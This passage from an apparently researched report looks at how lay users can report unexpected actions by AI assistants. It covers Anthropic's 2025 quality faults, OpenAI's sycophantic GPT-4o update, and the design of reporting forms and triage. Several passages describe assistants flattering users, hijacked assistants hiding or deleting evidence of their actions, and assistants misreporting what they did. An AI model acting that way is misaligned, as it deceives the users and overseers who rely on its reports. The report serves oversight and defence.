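These percentages combine failure to notice with failure to report, because a doctor may not realise that a drug caused the symptoms. But *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian result that poor noticing is unlikely to explain. Over six years, Canada recorded 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them.

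Under-reporting varies by place, however. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. This hospital may be unusual, but its result shows that reporting isn't always very low when staff notice something serious.

### Why people stay silent

In *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. The most common reason was ignorance, which appeared in ten studies. Some patients had not recognised a side effect, and others didn't know that they could report one or how to do it. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study. The studies asked different questions in different countries, so these figures don't give a reliable typical value.

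Inexperienced users of AI assistants may not know how to report what they notice. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about giving feedback to chatbots. Five of them, including school teachers, retired people and domestic helpers, had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. None of the five had known about the ways to give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Five people are too few to show how common this is, but they are closer to lay users than the other 11, who came from technology companies and universities.

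Even people who know where to report may find it too much trouble. In the studies that measured this, between 4% and 17% of patients said reporting took too long, made work for them or should be easier. Several experienced chatbot users told Sharma and colleagues that they just repeated or reworded a request when an answer was wrong, and some said they found it hard to explain what was wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that pressing a feedback button does almost nothing to help users finish their task.

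Trust in a product's maker can lead people to doubt that a report is needed. Between 15% and 36% of patients in the relevant studies gave reasons for not reporting that Costa and colleagues class as complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market or that doctors already know about the serious side effects. A user of an assistant might similarly assume that the company already knows about a fault. People in the smart-home experiment also dismissed odd behavior they had noticed.

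There is less evidence about self-blame. Costa and colleagues looked for fear and guilt, which are on an older list of reasons for under-reporting, but found neither among patients' reasons. This may not apply to assistants, because a patient who takes a pill as directed has little reason to blame herself for a rash, whereas a user wrote the request that the assistant misread. The students who used Copilot often blamed their own prompts for odd results, and someone who had told an agent it could "Always" accept offers might well blame himself for an unwanted sale. No study seems to have measured how many reports self-blame prevents.

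Reporting can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, and the analysis in *Who's in Charge?* included everything before the rated message. A user who reports an unwanted payment might therefore also give the company other people's emails, if the assistant had quoted them from her inbox. This is a sensible reason to hesitate, but there seem to be no published figures on how many users it deters.

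Some patients were reluctant to report because the authorities had not replied to earlier reports or acted on them. Lain and colleagues tested whether replies affect how much employees report. Half of the employees got a reply whenever they reported an email, while the other half got one only when the email was harmless. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

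This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers assigned the two kinds of reply at random, but then moved people who had reported only harmless emails from the confirmation group to the comparison group. People who send many reports are more likely to have been right at least once, so the move would have concentrated frequent reporters in the confirmation group. Replies may well encourage reporting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

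### Complaints about Claude in 2025

When users report a fault, the company still has to work out what is wrong. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate faults.

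The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. The second, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from an update at about the same time and could prevent the model from choosing the most likely next word.

At first, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A fault this rare might barely change the number of complaints. If, hypothetically, people complained about 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones, the overall complaint rate would rise only from 1% to 1.03%, which is easy to mistake for chance.

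On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. In the invented example, that would raise the complaint rate to 1.64%. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

The reports also seemed to contradict one another. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The three faults also had different symptoms and affected different models. Together, the complaints looked like a random decline in quality and did not point to any one cause.

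Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. A user who complained on a public forum could alert Anthropic to a problem without giving engineers the conversation they needed to reproduce it.

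Anthropic reversed the change behind the strange characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. It removed the third fault from one model on 4 September too, and from another, Opus 3, on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched it. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. Users had therefore noticed a real problem weeks before the company understood it, and their reports later helped show how far it had spread.

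### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Earlier that year, OpenAI identified a fault in ChatGPT much faster. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and its own checks that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

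OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' warning and later called this the wrong decision.

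User feedback may have contributed to the fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People who enjoy a flattering answer have no reason to report it, and their approval can hide the problem from the company.

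Differences between the two cases probably affected how long diagnosis took. OpenAI's update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and changed the model's general manner, whereas Anthropic's first fault affected a small share of requests to one model. OpenAI also knew which update to suspect. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many complaints it received or separate their influence from that of its own checks, so its account can't show that users' reports revealed the fault. Both accounts come from the companies responsible for the faults.

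Both of these faults affected answers. Reports about actions should be easier to interpret, because a user can often name a specific event, such as the deletion of Bruno Lemos's database. The company can then look for the deletion in its command log, whereas no log entry marks an answer as worse than usual. But the log shows only what the assistant did. To decide whether a deletion or payment was unexpected, the company also needs to know what the user wanted.

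## Designing a reporting channel for lay users

A reporting channel is any way for a user to tell a company, public body or research group about an unexpected action by an AI assistant. A good channel combines the user's account of what she wanted with the company's log of what the assistant did. It also suits people who notice little, often misjudge the cause, and are in the middle of a task.

Lay users are worth asking because they sometimes find faults that experts miss. Shen and colleagues named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), which describes how people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use every day. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites cases in search engines, review sites and machine translation where users found problems that expert auditors had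 missed.

This research shows that users can find faults, but not how often they do. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that Shen and colleagues relied on cases that were already prominent on social media, which favours faults that make a funny or shocking post. An unrequested inbox search is also harder to post than a bad translation, because it usually doesn't appear on the screen. Dai and colleagues propose permanent channels that collect reports about one system and look for patterns in them. As far as they know, no public channel of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

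### Where the report button goes

A report button is easiest to find beside the action it concerns. If the assistant shows a short list of the changes it made, each line could have a link reading "I didn't ask for this". Mittal and colleagues likewise suggest simple tools for flagging unexpected behaviour as it happens. By clicking the link, a user shows the company which action she means without having to look for a form.

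*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers consulted, whose work includes finding such faults, didn't know about existing reporting channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and lay users are unlikely to know more.

Many users discover an unexpected action only after they have closed the assistant, as Annica Benning did when she got a confirmation email for a bikini. The reporting link should also appear in the assistant's history and in any receipt or notification the assistant sends. The link should work for at least a few weeks, because a user may not notice a payment until the bank statement arrives.

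People other than the user may be the first to notice an unexpected action. Shane Mac's employee saw the bank balances on Slack before Mac knew they were there, and if an assistant sends a user's sister an odd message about teapots, she may be the only person who notices. A channel that accepts reports only from account holders would exclude both. Each message an assistant sends could include a note that an assistant sent it and an address for reporting problems.

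### Why the assistant can't be the only route

Many users will complain to the assistant itself, because the conversation is already open. The app can offer the report form when someone types "I never told you to do that." But if a hijacked assistant handles the complaint, it can explain the action away, write a misleading report or send nothing. The hijacked assistant in HAT-Lab's email job deleted the messages that would have exposed it. An assistant that hasn't been hijacked may also describe its own actions wrongly, as assistants sometimes do in their closing messages.

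Ordinary software outside the model should run the report button, as it does for the most dependable permission prompts, and send reports straight to the company so that the model can't change or cancel them. Users also need a web page or phone line that works without logging in, in case an intruder controls the account. The company should publicise the address or number widely, because a hijacked assistant could display a false "report a problem" link that steals passwords.

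No experiment seems to have compared these routes. The case for keeping them separate from the model is based on what hijacked assistants can do, not on evidence that separate routes bring in more reports.

### What to ask the user

The form should ask for what the user expected and what happened, since she knows both better than anyone else. Four questions would be enough:

1. What did you want the assistant to do?
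2. What did it do that you didn't expect?
3. Did it spend money, send something, delete something, open private information, save a note about you, or leave something out of an answer? ("Not sure" is a possible answer.)
4. Is money, an account or anyone's safety at risk now?

A user might give her request as "Put a present in my basket" and the unexpected action as "It messaged my sister," then tick "send something". An investigator can look for that message in the log. "My assistant has been hacked" would be less useful because it is a guess about the cause and leaves out what the assistant did.

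Users often guess wrong about the cause, as the experiments with smart-home devices and heating systems showed. A required question about the cause would collect many more such guesses, and some people would probably give up when they reached that question.

Longpre and colleagues designed their own form, FLARE-AI, mainly for researchers. It starts with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, compared with four to 20 in the 12 existing systems. This was a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and the organisations that receive reports, which wanted detail.

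A lay version could borrow the short compulsory part and the branching, but the question about bad intent requires users to diagnose the problem. A user who finds two teapots in her basket can't know whether a stranger could cause that deliberately. The question about child abuse material should stay, because even submitting such material as evidence may be illegal. FLARE-AI stops these reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

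Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They ran into ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which Longpre and colleagues then fixed. Lay users would presumably run into such problems more often, but the published tests didn't include any lay users. The team left it to future research to measure whether the form increases reporting.

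Better evidence supports giving examples, as question 3 does, because the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed recognised many kinds of failure they hadn't recalled unprompted. Examples can also influence what people report, so users should describe the event in their own words before they see the list.

### What to attach automatically

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. A lay user may not know even the name, but the app can fill in all these details.

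The action record is the most useful attachment and also the most intrusive. It may contain the page with the hidden instruction, which the user never saw, but also a letter from her doctor or emails from people who never agreed to share them. Without any of the record, investigators may be unable to reproduce the fault, a problem Anthropic's engineers had in 2025. However, the user may decide not to report the fault if the app attaches the whole record.

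One compromise is to attach the record in stages. At first, the report would include only the commands that ran, when they ran, and the software versions. The user could check the report and remove items before sending it. The company would keep a sealed copy of the page and message contents for perhaps 30 days, and investigators could open it only if they needed it and the user agreed.

This arrangement can still expose private information, since even a list of web addresses can reveal that someone visited a clinic's website. The contents may also be the only evidence of an attack. Without them, an investigator might see that the assistant opened an email and then made a payment, but not that the email contained an instruction to pay. Some users will object to the company keeping a sealed copy, and they should still be able to send a report without a record.

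FLARE-AI gives reporters more control. They can create and download a report without the system storing it, then choose who receives it. This suits a researcher who is negotiating with several companies, but a lay user might download the file and never send it. There seem to be no published figures on how many users would share their records under any of these arrangements.

### Sorting the reports

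Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency, likely cause and who should handle them. Question 4 helps staff judge urgency. If a user says a payment she didn't want is still pending, staff can find it in the log and try to stop it before they know the cause.

After that, the company can either resolve each report separately or look for patterns across them. Of the two American systems that Dai, Raji and colleagues compare, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes the first approach. It passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer the customer. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, even though academics have found troubling ones.

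Users of AI assistants need a reporting channel where staff investigate individual complaints and also look for patterns across reports. Someone who has lost money on a payment wants an answer about that payment, but a fault that affects thousands of people may be visible only as a pattern. For example, doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is used to find side effects that people report unusually often, and it took later analysis of its reports to show that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

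### How many reports it takes

Suppose users notice 8.6% of hijackings, as HAT-Lab's participants did under the mildest warning, and 10% of those who notice send a report. The 10% is an assumption. Each affected user then reports with probability 0.086 × 0.10 = 0.86%. If users act independently, the formula used earlier for phishing reports gives the chances in the table.

| Affected users | Chance of at least one report | Average number of reports |
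|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 58% | 0.86 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.3 |

If a fault affects 500 users, the company will almost certainly receive a report of it, but it also has to recognise that report among the unfounded ones. If it gets an average of 200 unfounded reports a day, for example about features that are working as intended, and these arrive at random, the daily total has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. An extra 4.3 reports would not stand out. A fault would have to affect about 4,900 users in one day to raise the total by three standard deviations.

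Grouping the reports makes the same 4.3 much easier to see. The table assumes that unfounded reports spread evenly across the groups and that all genuine ones fall into one group.

| How the company groups reports | Unfounded reports per group per day | Standard deviation | Size of the extra 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 200 | 14 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 20 types of action | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 standard deviations |
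| 400 combinations of action and website | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 standard deviations |

However, dividing reports into so many groups also makes false alerts more likely. With 400 groups, at least one would reach four reports by chance on about half of all days. If the company set the alert threshold at five reports, it would get a false alert about once every two weeks. It would then detect a fault affecting 500 users in a day about half the time, and one affecting 1,000 users about 95% of the time.

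Real reports would be harder to sort. They arrive in bursts after news stories, so the total would vary by more than 14. People could also send false reports to discredit a shop or bury genuine complaints. Narrow groups can separate reports of a single attack if it affects users in different ways. Grouping by type of action would at least keep reports of unwanted purchases together. To group by website, the company needs the attached record, because a user may not know which pages the assistant opened.

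*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) gives a way to test whether some users are having more trouble than others, by comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users. If people with a new shopping feature are 4% of users but send 12% of reports, the ratio of the two shares, β, is 3. The group may also send more reports per real incident than users in general, so the company has to assume an upper limit, b, on that ratio. Incidents are then at least β/b times as common in the group as among all users. That means at least twice as common if b is 1.5, but if b is 3, the figures are compatible with no extra risk.

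Checking such figures every day makes it more likely that a coincidence will cause a false alarm, so the method uses statistical tests that limit that overall risk however long the monitoring lasts. On past vaccine and mortgage data, it identified groups already known to have suffered more harm, using a fraction of the reports or decisions researchers had originally needed. Nobody seems to have tried it on unexpected actions by assistants, and a company would have to estimate b from other evidence.

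A reporting channel can catch widespread faults even if very few users report them, provided that users can notice the fault and the company groups the reports well. An attack on one person is harder to catch. The chance of a report is 0.86%, and any report would be one among about 200 others, with no pattern to make it stand out. Even if everyone who noticed an attack reported it, the chance of a report would be only 8.6%.

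A better reporting form can't overcome that limit. The company has to protect a single victim mainly through measures that don't depend on her noticing, such as limits on what the assistant may do. Few victims report, but the company needs to check each serious case they do report, however unusual it is.

### Who investigates

The company that makes the assistant is the obvious first investigator because it has the logs, knows what it changed recently and can withdraw a faulty update. However, it may prefer not to investigate thoroughly or publish what it finds. An outside body doesn't have this conflict of interest, but it can see the logs only if the company cooperates or the law requires the company to share them.

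American aviation deals with a similar conflict by having a separate agency collect reports. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator and collects confidential reports of safety incidents. People who report problems are also offered limited immunity from enforcement, so that they can do so without fear of punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that incident reporting under the EU AI Act should follow aviation by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators.

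Confidentiality and immunity matter to pilots because a report may reveal their own mistake. Users of assistants seldom risk punishment, but someone who chose "Always" at Muse's permission prompt might expect the company to blame them. The closest equivalent to immunity would be a promise not to refuse a refund or close an account because of a report. Pilots are also trained to recognize a normal flight, so the aviation system's success is weak evidence that lay users would send equally useful reports.

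Aviation also has specialists who investigate incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases, which cover many industries, have no such investigators. A database can record that an assistant deleted someone's files, but the people who run it can't obtain the command log to find out why.

Investigators should also pass on what they learn, because a hidden instruction on a web page may hijack several companies' assistants. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one report to several developers and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that label reports and forward them to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, could receive every report about one of its models. Lay users can't judge which companies a fault affects, so investigators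 should remove personal details from their reports and then choose the recipients.

### What the user hears back

The first reply to a user's report should arrive at once, with a reference number and practical advice, such as how to cancel a payment or disconnect the assistant from the user's email. In a later reply, investigators should explain in plain words whether the assistant was using a feature the user can switch off, malfunctioned, or was hijacked. Sometimes they won't be able to tell, and they should say so.

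Evidence from patients and from employees who reported phishing suggests that replies encourage people to report again. It doesn't show how users would respond to being told that their report was mistaken, which would be the usual reply if most reports are unfounded.

An automatic reply that nothing was wrong could do harm if it is sent only because a report matches no known fault. It may dismiss the only report of an attack on one person. A more accurate reply would be "Your report doesn't match any fault we know of."

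Users might also like to know whether the same thing has happened to others. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite research in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour was harmful, especially when they didn't know how other people had experienced it. But publishing the number of similar reports may prompt people to send more. The reports would then no longer be independent, and a sudden rise in one group would be harder to interpret.

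### Routes that exist now

Suppose a user happens to discover that an assistant searched her inbox without being asked. In ChatGPT or Claude, she could press the dislike button and describe the search in a comment. She can write any complaint there, but the button is for rating an answer, and the answer may have been fine. OpenAI also has a "Report Content" form for general users, which covers content that breaks the company's policies or isn't what the user expected. It's not obvious that a search counts as content. The form also has at least six compulsory fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports.

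Bounty programmes pay or credit people who find flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched one for safety problems that covers agents, but it is for researchers. It requires a reported hijacking to be repeatable at least half the time, and a report about other harmful actions to show "plausible and material harm". A user whose inbox was searched once could rarely meet either condition. The Anthropic and Google programmes that Longpre and colleagues examined are for security vulnerabilities.

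The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions about any company's system. However, it mostly collects events that have appeared in the news, so it is unlikely to include a private search that nobody has written about.

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, created a way for members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". They can do so confidentially through a portal linked from the state Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the term covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which are far more serious than an assistant searching a user's inbox without being asked.

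The portal would also be a poor fit for lay users with a more serious case. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the reporting mechanism to collect the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Most users could supply only the date and the description.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues point to Articles 85 and 87 of the EU AI Act as provisions for reports by individuals. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant national authority. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, although some duties begin later. The Act has no general rule that an assistant may do only what its user asked, so the user would have to connect the search to a specific breach. A complaint under data protection law might suit her case better.

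| Route | Who may report | What qualifies | Operating now? | Would an unrequested search count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike button in ChatGPT or Claude | Any user | Any unsatisfactory answer | Yes | Yes, if she describes it |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Users and developers | Content that breaks policy or expectations | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Repeatable hijackings, or actions with material harm | Yes | Rarely |
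| Anthropic's and Google's vulnerability programmes | Mainly security researchers | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | Only if it revealed a vulnerability |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or potential harm, usually with news coverage | Yes | Unlikely |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone, but designed with researchers | Any flaw, hazard or incident | As a demonstration | Probably |
| California's SB 53 portal | The public and developers | Death, injury or catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
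| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A breach of the Act | In law, but access depends on the national authority | Only if it broke the Act |

The dislike button is therefore the only established route that clearly accepts her report, and it sends the report only to the company whose assistant made the search. In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, Gailmard, Spence and Ho propose a public system that would also collect reports of "unexpected behavior" from users. Such a system could accept a report of an unrequested search even if the search caused no visible harm, and could compare reports about different companies' assistants. It would need the grouping described above from the start, because its lower threshold would also let in many more unfounded reports.
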